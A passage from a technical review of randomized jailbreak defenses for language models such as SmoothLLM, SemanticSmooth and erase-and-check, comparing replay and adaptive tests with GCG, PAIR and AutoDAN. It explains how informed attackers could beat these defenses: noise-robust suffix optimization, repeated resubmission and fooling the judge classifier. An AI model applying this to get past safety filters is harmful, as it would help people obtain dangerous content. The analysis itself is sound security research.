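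The erase-and-check guarantee covers only harmful requests that the filter detects in their plain form. The DistilBERT filter was trained on 400 other AdvBench requests, so its score of 120 out of 120 may not carry over to different kinds of harmful request. Even for AdvBench, that score is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.5%.

The guarantee also depends on where the attacker adds tokens and how many. A guarantee for suffixes of up to 20 tokens doesn't cover a suffix of 21, and an attacker can easily add tokens. For suffixes, raising the limit d by one adds only one check. If the attacker can insert a block anywhere, the number of checks grows with the length of the prompt times d. If the attacker can scatter single tokens throughout the prompt, the procedure has to try every combination of up to d deletions. There are about 770,000 ways to delete up to six tokens from a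 30-token prompt, and Kumar and colleagues measured an average of 28 seconds per prompt at that setting, even with the small filter.

All these versions assume that the original request is still present, word for word, among the attack's tokens. PAIR rewrites the request, so deleting tokens can't recover the original, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

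## The developers' tests against fixed attacks

Since the mathematical guarantees cover so little, the evidence for these defenses comes mostly from tests. Researchers usually attack an undefended model, save the attack prompts, and then replay them against the same model with the defense added. These prompts are fixed attacks because the attacker doesn't know about the defense and can't adapt to it.

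Most of the results below date from 2023 and 2024, and Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are several generations behind current models.

### GCG suffixes

Robey and colleagues used GCG to generate attack suffixes for the AdvBench requests against Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. They replayed the suffixes against SmoothLLM with 2 to 10 copies and noise from 5% to 20%, repeated everything five times, and scored the responses with the keyword rule. With swap noise and more than six copies, the attack success rate fell from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama-2. With two copies and 10% noise, the rate was 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama-2.

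Robey and colleagues also checked whether a longer search helps the attacker. They saved 100 suffixes for each model at every 50th step of the 500-step search and replayed each version. Longer searches tended to produce more successful suffixes, but SmoothLLM still reduced the success rate to close to zero with enough copies and noise. This result is limited evidence of robustness because GCG was optimizing against the undefended model throughout.

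Suffixes made on Vicuna also worked on some closed models, succeeding 28.7% of the time on GPT-3.5, 24.9% on Google's PaLM 2, 5.6% on GPT-4 and 1.6% on Claude 2. SmoothLLM cut all of these rates to below 1%, though Claude 2's was already low. About two months earlier, Zou and colleagues had measured a 34.5% success rate for the same transfer to GPT-4, and Robey and colleagues suspect that OpenAI patched the model in between. A fixed attack can therefore stop working for reasons unrelated to the defense being tested.

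For the closed models, Robey and colleagues tried 30 combinations of five noise levels (q) and six numbers of copies (N), and plotted the one with the lowest attack success rate. They chose the settings for their headline chart in a similar way. Someone who deploys SmoothLLM has to choose N and q before the attack arrives. For GCG the choice probably matters little, since many settings work about equally well.

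### PAIR prompts and the perplexity filter

A much simpler defense also stops GCG. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a prompt of n tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big),$$

which is low for ordinary sentences and very high for gibberish. A perplexity filter blocks every prompt above some threshold. It makes no altered copies and takes no vote.

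Robey and colleagues compared the two defenses on JailbreakBench, a public benchmark from 2024 that provides harmful requests, stored attack prompts and a standard judge. SmoothLLM used ten copies and 5% noise. The filter's threshold was the highest perplexity among the benchmark's plain requests. The researchers also tried deleting every word that isn't in a dictionary. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

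| Attack | Defense | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | None | 82 | 4 | 76 | 50 |
| PAIR | Dictionary words only | 82 | 4 | 76 | 50 |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81 | 4 | 15 | 43 |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47 | 1 | 12 | 25 |
| GCG | None | 58 | 2 | 34 | 1 |
| GCG | Dictionary words only | 10 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

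Against GCG, the filter does as well as SmoothLLM, and even the dictionary rule removes most of the attacks. If GCG were the only threat, running the model ten times per prompt would be hard to justify.

SmoothLLM outperforms the filter only on PAIR, where it cuts the average success rate across the four models by 60%, compared with 32% for the filter. Almost all of this advantage comes from Vicuna and GPT-4, though nearly half of the PAIR prompts for Vicuna and a quarter of those for GPT-4 still succeed against SmoothLLM. On GPT-3.5 the filter nearly matches SmoothLLM, which is odd, because a fluent prompt should pass the filter no matter which model it targets. The PAIR prompts for GPT-3.5 may have contained unusual text.

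Robey and colleagues report a 29-fold reduction for GPT-3.5 in the paper's main text, but a sixfold reduction in the table. The larger figure comes from the headline chart, for which they picked the best setting and used Llama Guard as the judge. Both choices could account for the difference.

These numbers also vary by chance. A second table in the same paper reports SmoothLLM results again for the same benchmark and settings, but with GCG succeeding 3% of the time on GPT-4 instead of 0%. A gap of two or three percentage points is therefore very weak evidence that one defense is better than another.

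Robey and colleagues report results for two more attacks, with GPT-4 as the judge. RandomSearch combines a handwritten template with a suffix found by random changes, and AmpleGCG uses a model trained to generate suffixes. They say SmoothLLM reduces the success rates of both to near zero, but this evidently doesn't hold for every model and test set. For RandomSearch on Vicuna, Hase and colleagues cite a success rate of 68% under SmoothLLM from JailbreakBench, compared with 96% in their own test without a defense. On Llama-2, the JailbreakBench figure is 0%.

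The abstract claims state-of-the-art robustness against all four attacks in the 2024 version, but only "improved robustness" in the 2025 journal version. The weaker claim fits the evidence better.

### The same defense in other developers' tests

Developers of rival defenses have also tested SmoothLLM. Their results are a useful check because they have no reason to search for its best settings, though they do have a motive to make it look weak. All four tests below used a version of Vicuna. Each arrow goes from the attack success rate without a defense to the rate with SmoothLLM.

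| Test | Copies and noise | Judge | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues, on JailbreakBench | 10, 5% | The benchmark's | 58 → 1 | 82 → 47 |
| Ji and colleagues | 10, 10% | GPT-3.5 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 46 |
| Hase and colleagues | 10, 10% | Llama-3-70B | 94 → 7 | 84 → 66 |
| Lin and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | 95 → 9 | 98 → 52 |

In all the tests, SmoothLLM stopped more than 90% of the GCG suffixes that would otherwise have worked, but roughly half or more of the PAIR prompts still worked. Hase and colleagues found the weakest effect on PAIR, although they used twice as much noise as Robey and colleagues did on the same benchmark.

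Both of these teams ran GCG prompts from JailbreakBench on Vicuna-13B, but one measured an attack success rate of 58% without a defense and the other 94%. Differences between the judges probably explain much of this gap, so the drop within each row is more informative than a comparison between rows.

### RA-LLM, RESTA and SemanticSmooth

Cao and colleagues tested RA-LLM on open models in 2023, using optimized adversarial prompts and popular handwritten jailbreaks. They report that it cut attack success rates from nearly 100% to around 10% or less. RA-LLM needs a much smaller share of refused copies than SmoothLLM to reject a prompt, which might explain why it did well on fluent jailbreaks. But the comparison is loose, because the fluent jailbreaks in RA-LLM's tests were handwritten, while those in SmoothLLM's tests were PAIR prompts.

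RESTA, which adds noise to embeddings, did better than SmoothLLM in its developers' tests on Vicuna. Using ten noisy copies and the stronger of two noise levels, Hase and colleagues cut the success rate of GCG to 2% and of PAIR to 30%. With less noise, which preserves more of the model's usefulness, the rates were 9% and 50%. When they kept RESTA's token-by-token vote but replaced the embedding noise with character noise, GCG succeeded 44% of the time and PAIR 63%, so most of the protection seems to come from the embedding noise. As in the SmoothLLM sweep, the reported results are for selected settings. The kind of noise used against RandomSearch differs from the kind used against GCG and PAIR, and a deployed defense can't switch noise to suit the incoming attack.

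Ji and colleagues tested SemanticSmooth on 50 distinct AdvBench requests. The full set of 520 is repetitive, and Robey and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-building instructions in it. Every smoothing defense used ten copies of each prompt, and GPT-3.5 judged the responses. The table shows success rates in percent for PAIR and for AutoDAN, which refines handwritten jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm.

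| Defense | PAIR, Vicuna | PAIR, Llama-2 | PAIR, GPT-3.5 | AutoDAN, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 86 | 92 | 100 |
| SmoothLLM, swap noise | 46 | 36 | 60 | 56 |
| SpellCheck only | 52 | 60 | 62 | 50 |
| Summarize only | 28 | 28 | 34 | 28 |
| Random choice of rewrites | 44 | 46 | 38 | 44 |
| Trained policy | 20 | 24 | 28 | 26 |
| Erase-and-check | 10 | 0 | 12 | 2 |

Rewriting a prompt isn't reliably better than adding character noise. Against PAIR, SpellCheck does slightly worse than SmoothLLM on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 and much worse on Llama-2. Choosing rewrites at random does much better than SmoothLLM on GPT-3.5, about the same on Vicuna and worse on Llama-2. The consistent gains come from rewrites that remove a lot of the prompt, as Summarize does, or from the trained policy.

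The policy had trained on other prompts from GCG and PAIR, so it had an advantage on those two attacks. AutoDAN is a fairer test because the training data didn't include it. On AutoDAN, the policy still did much better than a random choice (26% compared with 44%), but only about as well as Summarize alone.

With 50 requests, a measured rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 33%, so this test can distinguish the policy from SmoothLLM but not from Summarize. Erase-and-check had the lowest rates in the table but greatly reduced ordinary performance.

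### A 2026 comparison with one newer model

In May 2026, Lin and colleagues compared these methods with Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing on Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B, a more recent open model from Alibaba. They used GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, which automatically searches for jailbreak strategies and combines the ones that work. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rates on AdvBench requests, in percent, were as follows.

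| Defense | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 31 | 60 | 64 |
| Perplexity filter | 80 | 31 | 60 | 64 |
| SmoothLLM | 52 | 24 | 53 | 56 |
| SemanticSmooth, random | 56 | 16 | 52 | 56 |
| SemanticSmooth, policy | 44 | 6 | 46 | 38 |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, random | 51 | 6 | 52 | 49 |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, policy | 38 | 1 | 38 | 31 |
| Erase-and-check | 37 | 14 | 34 | 40 |

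On Qwen2.5, erase-and-check is the only defense without a trained policy that helps much. SmoothLLM lowers the success rate from 60% to 53%, and repairing the damaged copies with randomly chosen rewrites gives 52%, the same as random rewrites alone. The trained policy lowers it further, to 38%. Lin and colleagues don't say which jailbreaks they trained the policy on. If these included AutoDAN-Turbo prompts, the result would be weak evidence of how well the defense handles an unfamiliar attack.

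GCG suffixes also resisted SmoothLLM unusually well on Qwen2.5. SmoothLLM reduced their success rate only from an already low 19.4% to 12.0%, so about 60% of the working suffixes still worked, compared with 9% on Vicuna in the same test. Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing with its policy brought the rate down to 1.0%, so Qwen2.5 does refuse nearly all of these requests once they are reworded. The remaining successes therefore seem unlikely to be mainly AdvBench requests that Qwen2.5 answers without a jailbreak. Perhaps Qwen2.5 understands text with typos better than the older models do. The fragility that Robey and colleagues found in suffixes for Vicuna and Llama-2 may not carry over to newer models.

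Lin and colleagues offer another comparison as evidence for the repair step. On Qwen2.5, GCG succeeds 10.3% of the time with disruption alone and 1.0% with the full method, which includes a trained policy. With randomly chosen rewrites instead, GCG succeeds 3.1% of the time, so the drop from 10.3% to 3.1% is the better estimate of what repair contributes by itself.

The paper's results for PAIR are hard to reconcile. In the main comparison, SmoothLLM lets through 52% of the attacks on Vicuna. In a separate test of one kind of disruption at a time, with ten copies and 10% noise, the same three kinds of character changes let through 72% to 78%. Changing whole words worked better against PAIR, letting through 50% to 60%, but worse against GCG, letting through 17% to 26% compared with 3% to 10% for character changes. The method therefore mixes word and character changes.

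### Confused replies and other errors by the judge

Robey and colleagues sometimes measured higher success rates at 20% noise with few copies. They attribute this to an "incoherency threshold", a noise level beyond which the model can no longer interpret the prompt.

In the developers' example, a request for a website that helps users cheat on exams is followed by a GCG suffix. After 20% of the characters had changed, Llama-2 thanked the user for the guidelines and gave the reply described earlier about unrelated words and symbols. That reply contains none of the 13 phrases in the keyword rule for open models, so the rule counts it as a jailbreak.

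The reply also called the statement not "factually coherent". That wording probably comes from Llama-2's standard system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede every conversation. The version that Hase and colleagues print includes an instruction to explain the problem if a question makes no sense or "is not factually coherent". The model was apparently following this instruction, and a model with other instructions might have given an apology that counted as a refusal.

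A short calculation shows why the effect appears with few copies. Suppose that no altered copy ever draws a harmful answer, but each has a 20% chance of drawing a confused reply that the rule labels 1. With two copies, the majority vote counts the attack as a success only if both replies are confused, so the measured success rate is 4% even though the attack never works. The rate falls to 2.7% with four copies and 0.6% with ten. If more than half of the copies drew confused replies, adding copies would instead raise the measured rate.

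The rule can also make the opposite error and count a harmful answer as a refusal. For closed models, Robey and colleagues used a longer list of phrases from Zou and colleagues' code. The list includes "a bit unclear", which catches some confused replies, but also "creativity", "positivity" and "self-care". A harmful answer that praises the user's creativity would match the list.

A judge that misses jailbreaks can hide SmoothLLM's failures, because SmoothLLM uses the judge in its vote and the test uses the same judge to score the result. Llama Guard, which Robey and colleagues used for PAIR in their headline chart, missed 47% of real jailbreaks in the test by Chao and colleagues. If an attack works on every altered copy and Llama Guard misses each harmful response independently with that probability, a vote over ten copies comes out as a jailbreak only 45% of the time. In the other 55%,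 SmoothLLM returns a harmful response that the judge has labeled safe, and the test records a successful defense. The measured success rate of the attack is then 45%, although the real rate is 100%. This is an illustration and not an estimate, because the responses to one request resemble each other, so real errors are unlikely to be independent.

Newer classifiers also make such errors. Hase and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 the stored prompts and responses from JailbreakBench. For GCG on Vicuna, it caught 79 of 80 jailbreaks but also flagged 10 of the 20 failed attempts. For PAIR, it missed 14 of 69 jailbreaks and flagged 9 of 13 failed attempts. It may have flagged failed attempts because the prompt contained a harmful request, even when the response was harmless.

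### Which prompts get replayed

The result of a replay test depends on which prompts the researchers saved. In the test by Ji and colleagues, replayed PAIR prompts worked on undefended Llama-2 86% of the time. When PAIR was run directly against undefended Llama-2 in the same paper, it succeeded for only 16% of requests, and Chao and colleagues had measured 4%. The replayed set probably consisted mostly of prompts that had already succeeded, which would also explain why all three attacks score 100% on undefended Vicuna.

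If so, the results measure what share of working jailbreaks the defense stops, not how often an attacker would succeed. PAIR's 24% against SemanticSmooth on Llama-2 is higher than the 16% it achieved with no defense, but this doesn't mean that the defense helps the attacker.

Replaying fixed prompts is a realistic test of one kind of attack, in which a user copies a jailbreak from a website and tries it once. SmoothLLM was very effective against such attacks with GCG suffixes on the 2023 models and moderately effective against those with PAIR prompts. But a low success rate for replayed prompts can't show that prompts able to beat the defense are rare, because the searches that produced the replayed prompts never had to get past it.

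The tests count the result of a single submission, but a user who can't write a new prompt can still resubmit the old one, and SmoothLLM draws fresh noise each time. If a suffix has a 1% chance of getting through on each attempt, 100 attempts will succeed at least once 63% of the time. A success rate below 1% might instead mean that a few suffixes nearly always work and the rest never do, so repetition would help the attacker little. The averages that Robey and colleagues report over five trials don't distinguish between these possibilities.

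## Tests with attackers who know the defense

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defense works and searches for a prompt that beats it, unlike in a replay test. Robey and colleagues call adaptive attacks the "gold standard" for testing robustness. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which studies a different type of defense, says credible safety claims require them because other tests overestimate robustness. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defenses. Success rates were above 90% against most of them, although the original tests of most had found rates near zero. None of the 12 was a smoothing defense, so the evidence on SmoothLLM and its successors must come from other tests.

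### A prompt that survives the noise

GCG lowers the loss, which measures how unlikely the model is to begin by agreeing, for one exact string. Standard SmoothLLM never runs the model on that string, so a low loss there is worth little. An informed attacker would look for a low average loss over the defense's noise:

$$\min_{S}\; \mathbb{E}_{Q\sim \mathbb{P}_q([G;S])}\big[\mathcal{L}(Q)\big],$$

where G is the request, S is the suffix, and $\mathbb{P}_q$ is the distribution of altered copies at noise level q. The attacker doesn't need to predict which characters will change. A suffix that is slightly worse than GCG's best as written, but nearly as good after most random changes, would do better against the defense.

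How often an attack must work on altered copies to get past a defense depends on the defense's counting rule. The table gives the chance that an attack gets past each defense at its usual settings, based on the share of altered copies on which it works. It assumes that the model refuses the other copies, that the copies are independent, and that the unaltered prompt works.

| Share of copies on which the attack works | SmoothLLM, 10 copies | RA-LLM, 20 copies | JailGuard, 8 copies |
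|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 40% | 17% | 0.03% | 0.07% |
| 60% | 63% | 5% | 2% |
| 80% | 97% | 63% | 17% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 96% | 43% |

An attack needs to work on a little over half the copies to have better than even odds of beating SmoothLLM. It needs to work on nearly four in five for RA-LLM and more than nine in ten for JailGuard. The stricter rules also reject more harmless prompts. The columns can't be used to rank the defenses, though, because each defense uses different noise. JailGuard's lightest mutators leave many short prompts unchanged, so an attack could work on 90% of JailGuard's copies without being very robust to noise.

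### Trying again

The earlier figure of 63% for 100 tries with a 1% chance each comes from a simple formula. If every try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A prompt therefore doesn't have to win the vote on average. The next table applies the formula to SmoothLLM with ten copies.

| Share of copies on which the attack works | Chance per submission | Submissions for an even chance |
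|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0003% | about 250,000 |
| 10% | 0.015% | about 4,700 |
| 20% | 0.6% | 109 |
| 30% | 4.7% | 15 |
| 40% | 17% | 4 |

Attackers need far fewer tries if their prompts survive perturbation slightly more often. Raising an attack's success rate on a single perturbed copy from 10% to 30% reduces the number of submissions needed from about 4,700 to about 15. A provider that suspends accounts after repeated harmful requests could make thousands of tries impractical, but it would have to act very quickly to stop an attacker who needs only four.

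By a rough estimate, ordinary GCG suffixes on Vicuna survived 10% swap noise in 14% to 37% of single copies. At the high end of that range, an attacker would need relatively few resubmissions to succeed. But the estimate averages over many suffixes and includes confused replies that the keyword rule counted as jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how many individual suffixes are worth resubmitting.

### What image defenses taught

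Researchers who study image classifiers have learned to distrust defenses that mainly make the attacker's search harder. Nasr and colleagues write that variants of known, simple attacks regularly broke defenses published at top conferences. They cite Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020), among others.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security," by Athalye and his coauthors, describes how a defense can block an attack without fixing the classifier. An attacker uses the gradient to find the small changes to an image that most increase the classifier's error. If a defense adds a step such as rounding the pixel values, the gradient becomes zero or useless, and attacks that rely on it fail. But the classifier may still make mistakes on images close to the original, and an attacker can look for them by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation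 or by searching without gradients. Randomness can also mislead an attack, since the gradient for one random draw may be wrong for the next, but an attacker can get a steadier gradient by averaging over many draws.

The proof for smoothed image classifiers rules out successful attacks that change the image by less than a set amount, even if the attacker knows the defense. SmoothLLM's guarantee doesn't cover new attack prompts, so its resistance to informed attackers has to be tested.

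### SmoothLLM's own adaptive test

Robey and colleagues first argue that SmoothLLM as a whole is non-differentiable, because it picks its response at random and its vote jumps between 0 and 1. Because GCG needs gradients, they conclude that SmoothLLM "cannot be adaptively attacked by GCG".

The proposition rules out running GCG unmodified on the whole defense, but it has little bearing on informed attackers in general. Robey and colleagues note in the same appendix that the judge is usually non-differentiable too. Against an undefended model, GCG instead optimizes a substitute, the probability that the reply opens with an agreeing phrase. An attacker can look for a substitute for SmoothLLM in the same way. RandomSearch, one of the attacks in their replay tests, doesn't need gradients because it finds suffixes through random changes.

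Robey and colleagues then looked for a substitute themselves. The obvious choice is GCG's loss averaged over N altered copies, but GCG can't average the copies' gradients when their sizes differ. For a suffix of t tokens, the gradient is a grid with t rows and one column for every token in the model's vocabulary. Character noise changes how a suffix splits into tokens, so one copy might have 24 tokens and another 27. This mismatch appeared within several steps of the search.

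This obstacle looks less serious than the proposition implies. GCG uses gradients only to shortlist replacement tokens, then chooses among them by computing the loss. Each loss is a single number, so an attacker can average losses over copies of different lengths. The attacker would need another way to make the shortlist, and the candidates might be worse, but the attacker could still compute the objective.

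Robey and colleagues instead moved the noise from characters to tokens. Their surrogate for SmoothLLM is

$$\min_{S}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big([\text{Tok}(G); Z_j]\big), \qquad Z_j \sim \mathbb{Q}_q(\text{Tok}(S)),$$

where Tok splits text into tokens and each $Z_j$ is a copy of the suffix with q% of its tokens randomly altered. Every copy now has the same length, so GCG can average the gradients. They optimized suffixes against this surrogate and then tried them on the real SmoothLLM with ten copies, at several noise levels. The suffixes were "no stronger" than ones optimized for the undefended model.

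The abstract describes SmoothLLM as "resistant against adaptive GCG attacks", a broader claim than the experiment supports. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the finding in almost the same words and describes the same test, so it doesn't independently confirm the result.

The surrogate's noise differs from SmoothLLM's in two important ways. First, the surrogate alters only the suffix, while SmoothLLM also alters the request. The search therefore optimized each suffix to work next to an unaltered request, which never occurs under SmoothLLM.

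Second, the surrogate's noise is probably much milder than SmoothLLM's. At q = 10%, the surrogate alters two tokens of a 20-token suffix, while SmoothLLM's swap noise changes about nine or ten of the suffix's 95 characters, spread over about eight tokens. If the surrogate and the defense used the same q, a suffix optimized to tolerate two altered tokens could easily fail with eight.

The attack may also have failed because the search was weak. Nasr and colleagues describe gradient-based attacks on language models as still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. Measuring how often the new suffixes survived the surrogate's own token noise would help identify the cause. If they survived it but failed against SmoothLLM, the likely cause would be the mismatch between the two kinds of noise. If they failed against both, the search did not find suffixes that could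 withstand even the surrogate's noise. Either way, the result would not rule out a better attack.

Robey and colleagues seem to accept that whether an algorithm can jailbreak SmoothLLM is an open question. They write that it has no straightforward answer, and they list attacks that build randomness into the search as a direction for future research.

### AutoDAN and PAIR run on the defended model

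An attack that needs only the target's answers can run on a defended model without a surrogate. Ji and colleagues ran PAIR and AutoDAN directly on defended models. AutoDAN also needs the model's next-token probabilities, which GPT-3.5 doesn't provide, so they ran it only on Vicuna and Llama-2. Each test used 50 harmful requests.

Because the undefended success rates differ between the replayed and direct tests, the table shows each attack's success rate against the defense as a percentage of its undefended rate. A value of 100% would mean the defense did not reduce the attack's success.

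| Attack and model | SmoothLLM (swap), replayed | SmoothLLM (swap), direct | SemanticSmooth (policy), replayed | SemanticSmooth (policy), direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna | 46% | 63% | 20% | 45% |
| PAIR, GPT-3.5 | 65% | 69% | 30% | 38% |
| PAIR, Llama-2 | 42% | 25% | 28% | 13% |
| AutoDAN, Vicuna | 56% | 62% | 26% | 47% |
| AutoDAN, Llama-2 | 13% | 78% | 0% | 50% |

In four of the five rows, both defenses look weaker when the attack runs against them directly. The exception, PAIR on Llama-2, is hardly informative, because PAIR succeeded on only eight of the 50 requests even without a defense.

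Replaying attack prompts can make a defense look stronger than it is, as AutoDAN's results on Llama-2 show. SmoothLLM stopped most of the replayed prompts, but when AutoDAN attacked the defended model directly, it succeeded on 14 requests, compared with 18 without a defense. That difference could be due to chance. SemanticSmooth's trained policy stopped every replayed prompt, but the direct attack still succeeded on nine requests.

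Attack success rates changed most for erase-and-check, which had the lowest rates in the replay tests. On Vicuna, replayed AutoDAN prompts got past it for 1 of 50 requests, while AutoDAN run directly against it got past it for 30 of 50.

SemanticSmooth's policy still did better than SmoothLLM in every direct test. Against AutoDAN on Vicuna, for example, it let through 42% of the attacks, compared with 56% for SmoothLLM and 90% without a defense. Ji and colleagues describe SemanticSmooth as robust to adaptive attacks, which is too strong given how many succeeded, although it reduced the success rate by about half.

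### Adaptive PAIR in the Disrupt-and-Rectify tests

Lin and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2026, with PAIR as the only adaptive attack. The first number in each cell below is the success rate, in percent, of PAIR prompts made for the undefended model. The second is the success rate when PAIR attacked the defended model directly.

| Defense | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
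| SmoothLLM | 52 → 60 | 6 → 8 | 24 → 28 | 34 → 40 |
| SemanticSmooth, random | 42 → 48 | 6 → 8 | 26 → 26 | 28 → 34 |
| SemanticSmooth, policy | 22 → 28 | 4 → 4 | 14 → 16 | 24 → 22 |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, random | 36 → 40 | 2 → 4 | 20 → 24 | 22 → 30 |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, policy | 20 → 22 | 2 → 2 | 10 → 12 | 12 → 16 |
| No defense | 98 | 12 | 32 | 56 |

Most changes are small. All the rates are even percentages, which suggests that each test used 50 requests. The rise from 20% to 22% for Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing on Vicuna would then be one request, and SmoothLLM's rise from 52% to 60% would be four. No single comparison is strong evidence, but the rate rose in 16 of the 20 comparisons and fell in one, so the direct attack probably has a small advantage.

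Part of that advantage may come from having more attempts rather than from adapting. A replayed prompt gets one try, while PAIR's usual settings allow up to 90 queries per request, each with fresh noise. Some prompts could get through because of a lucky draw of perturbed copies.

On Qwen2.5, the newest model in the test, SmoothLLM made little difference. PAIR succeeded 28% of the time with SmoothLLM and 32% without a defense, a gap of about two requests. The trained version of Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing lowered the rate to 12%.

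An informed attacker might achieve higher rates than these. Lin and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that modifies an existing technique to get around the defense, but they describe no change to PAIR except its target. Refusals give PAIR's attacker model feedback that a story isn't working, but the model has no objective that favors stories that survive noise and rewriting.

Lin and colleagues chose PAIR because their defense is non-differentiable, which they say leaves only attacks that don't need access to the model's internals. They used another such attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, in their replay tests. Its replayed prompts, which weren't adapted to the defense, got past the trained version for 38% of requests on both Vicuna and Qwen2.5. PAIR, which was run directly against the defense and could adapt to it, succeeded for 22% and 12% respectively. Running the stronger AutoDAN-Turbo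 directly on the defended models would have been a more demanding test.

An attacker could also target the components around the model, such as SmoothLLM's judge or the policy networks that choose rewrites. Nasr and colleagues point out that safety classifiers are also machine learning models and can be fooled. If the judge classified a harmful response as harmless, the response would pass SmoothLLM's vote no matter how many copies produced it.

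### What the attacker has to pay

Defenders can reply that even a breakable defense can be worth having because it can make attacks require more computation. Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker has to do most of the computing. GCG uses about 256,000 model evaluations to find one suffix, which takes around 90 minutes on an A100, a data-center graphics processor. SmoothLLM typically uses 20 or fewer copies of the prompt. Robey and colleagues put the difference at five to six orders of magnitude, but with ten copies the ratio is 25,600, or a little over four orders of magnitude.

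These figures are for the computation GCG needs against an undefended model. Against SmoothLLM, averaging the loss over ten noisy copies would multiply the work by about ten, to 2.56 million evaluations or roughly 15 hours on the same processor. It is unclear from the results above whether this search would succeed, but if it did, the added computation would deter a casual user but not a well-funded one. Nasr and colleagues distinguish problems too hard for any existing computer, as in cryptography, from those that take a few days of processor time. They argue that a defense shouldn't count as secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster can overcome it in 24 hours.

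The attacker also runs the search only once, and anyone can reuse a suffix that works. With ten copies, SmoothLLM adds nine model runs to every prompt, including harmless ones. After about 28,000 prompts, these extra runs outnumber the evaluations needed for the GCG search.

With PAIR, by contrast, the defense takes more computation than the attack. SmoothLLM runs the model 900 times to answer an attack of 90 queries, and the attacker needs neither the model's weights nor a gradient search.

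The argument for these defenses is stronger when attackers don't adapt. Nasr and colleagues got past every detector they tested, but they concede that detectors can still be useful for blocking unsophisticated or opportunistic attempts. SmoothLLM blocks copied GCG suffixes on the 2023 models, but the same person could just as easily copy a fluent jailbreak instead.

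## Lost accuracy on ordinary prompts and added computation

Most prompts that reach a chat model are harmless, so the drawbacks of a smoothing defense fall mostly on ordinary users and the company running the model. Adding noise to a prompt or rewriting it can make the answer worse or cause the model to refuse by mistake. Running the model on many copies of each prompt also takes more computation and often more time.

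### Multiple-choice questions

Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on three sets of harmless multiple-choice questions. PIQA has questions about which of two methods would work for an everyday physical task, OpenBookQA has elementary science questions with four options, and ToxiGen has questions about whether a statement about a minority group is toxic. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 5% noise and 20 copies.

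| Benchmark | Guessing | Llama-2, no defense | Llama-2, swap | Llama-2, patch | Vicuna, no defense | Vicuna, swap | Vicuna, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50 | 76.7 | 64.3 | 70.3 | 77.4 | 66.1 | 71.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 33.8 | 24.8 | 25.6 | 33.1 | 23.2 | 25.8 |
| ToxiGen | about 50 | 51.6 | 46.5 | 49.3 | 52.9 | 48.8 | 49.4 |

On PIQA, patch noise lowers accuracy by about six percentage points and swap noise by 11 or 12. Patch noise removes about a quarter of Llama-2's advantage over guessing, and swap noise nearly half.

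Robey and colleagues describe the scores with and without the defense as "particularly close" on OpenBookQA and ToxiGen. But on OpenBookQA, both models fall from about 33% to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. The drop is small because the undefended models scored only about eight points above chance. ToxiGen provides little evidence about lost accuracy, since neither model does much better than guessing even without a defense.

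The losses are smaller with 2% noise. With patch noise and 20 copies, both models score about 73% on PIQA, and accuracy on OpenBookQA stays above 30% at every setting tested. But 2% noise changes only three characters of the average GCG prompt for Llama-2.

The PIQA scores also rise with the number of copies. For Llama-2 with 5% swap noise, the score is 55.1% with two copies and 64.3% with 20. Robey and colleagues explain that more copies give a better estimate of the majority vote. However, SmoothLLM votes on whether the responses are jailbreaks and then returns one of them at random, so it has no way to favor the most common answer. The rise suggests that this test took a vote over the answers themselves. (Mistaken refusals could also cause such a rise, but they should do so on OpenBookQA too, where extra copies made little difference.)

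If so, the table overstates how accurate SmoothLLM would be in use. A vote over two answers to a two-option question, with ties broken at random, is no more accurate than a single answer. The two-copy scores, which range from 55% to 60% at 5% noise, would then be a better estimate of the accuracy a user would get.

### Instructions with exact requirements

Ji and colleagues used two benchmarks closer to ordinary chat, where users mostly ask for text rather than a choice between options. InstructionFollow has 541 instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as writing in lowercase or ending with a given phrase. AlpacaEval has more general requests and measures how often GPT-4 prefers the tested model's response over one from an older OpenAI model. They ran every smoothing defense with ten copies of each prompt, and SmoothLLM with 10% noise.

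| Defense | Vicuna: rules | Vicuna: general | Llama-2: rules | Llama-2: general | GPT-3.5: rules | GPT-3.5: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 86.9 | 44.7 | 90.4 | 60.8 | 92.7 |
| SmoothLLM, swap | 18.7 | 58.7 | 14.3 | 67.9 | 38.3 | 77.6 |
| SmoothLLM, patch | 29.2 | 70.1 | 25.8 | 75.2 | 43.3 | 80.2 |
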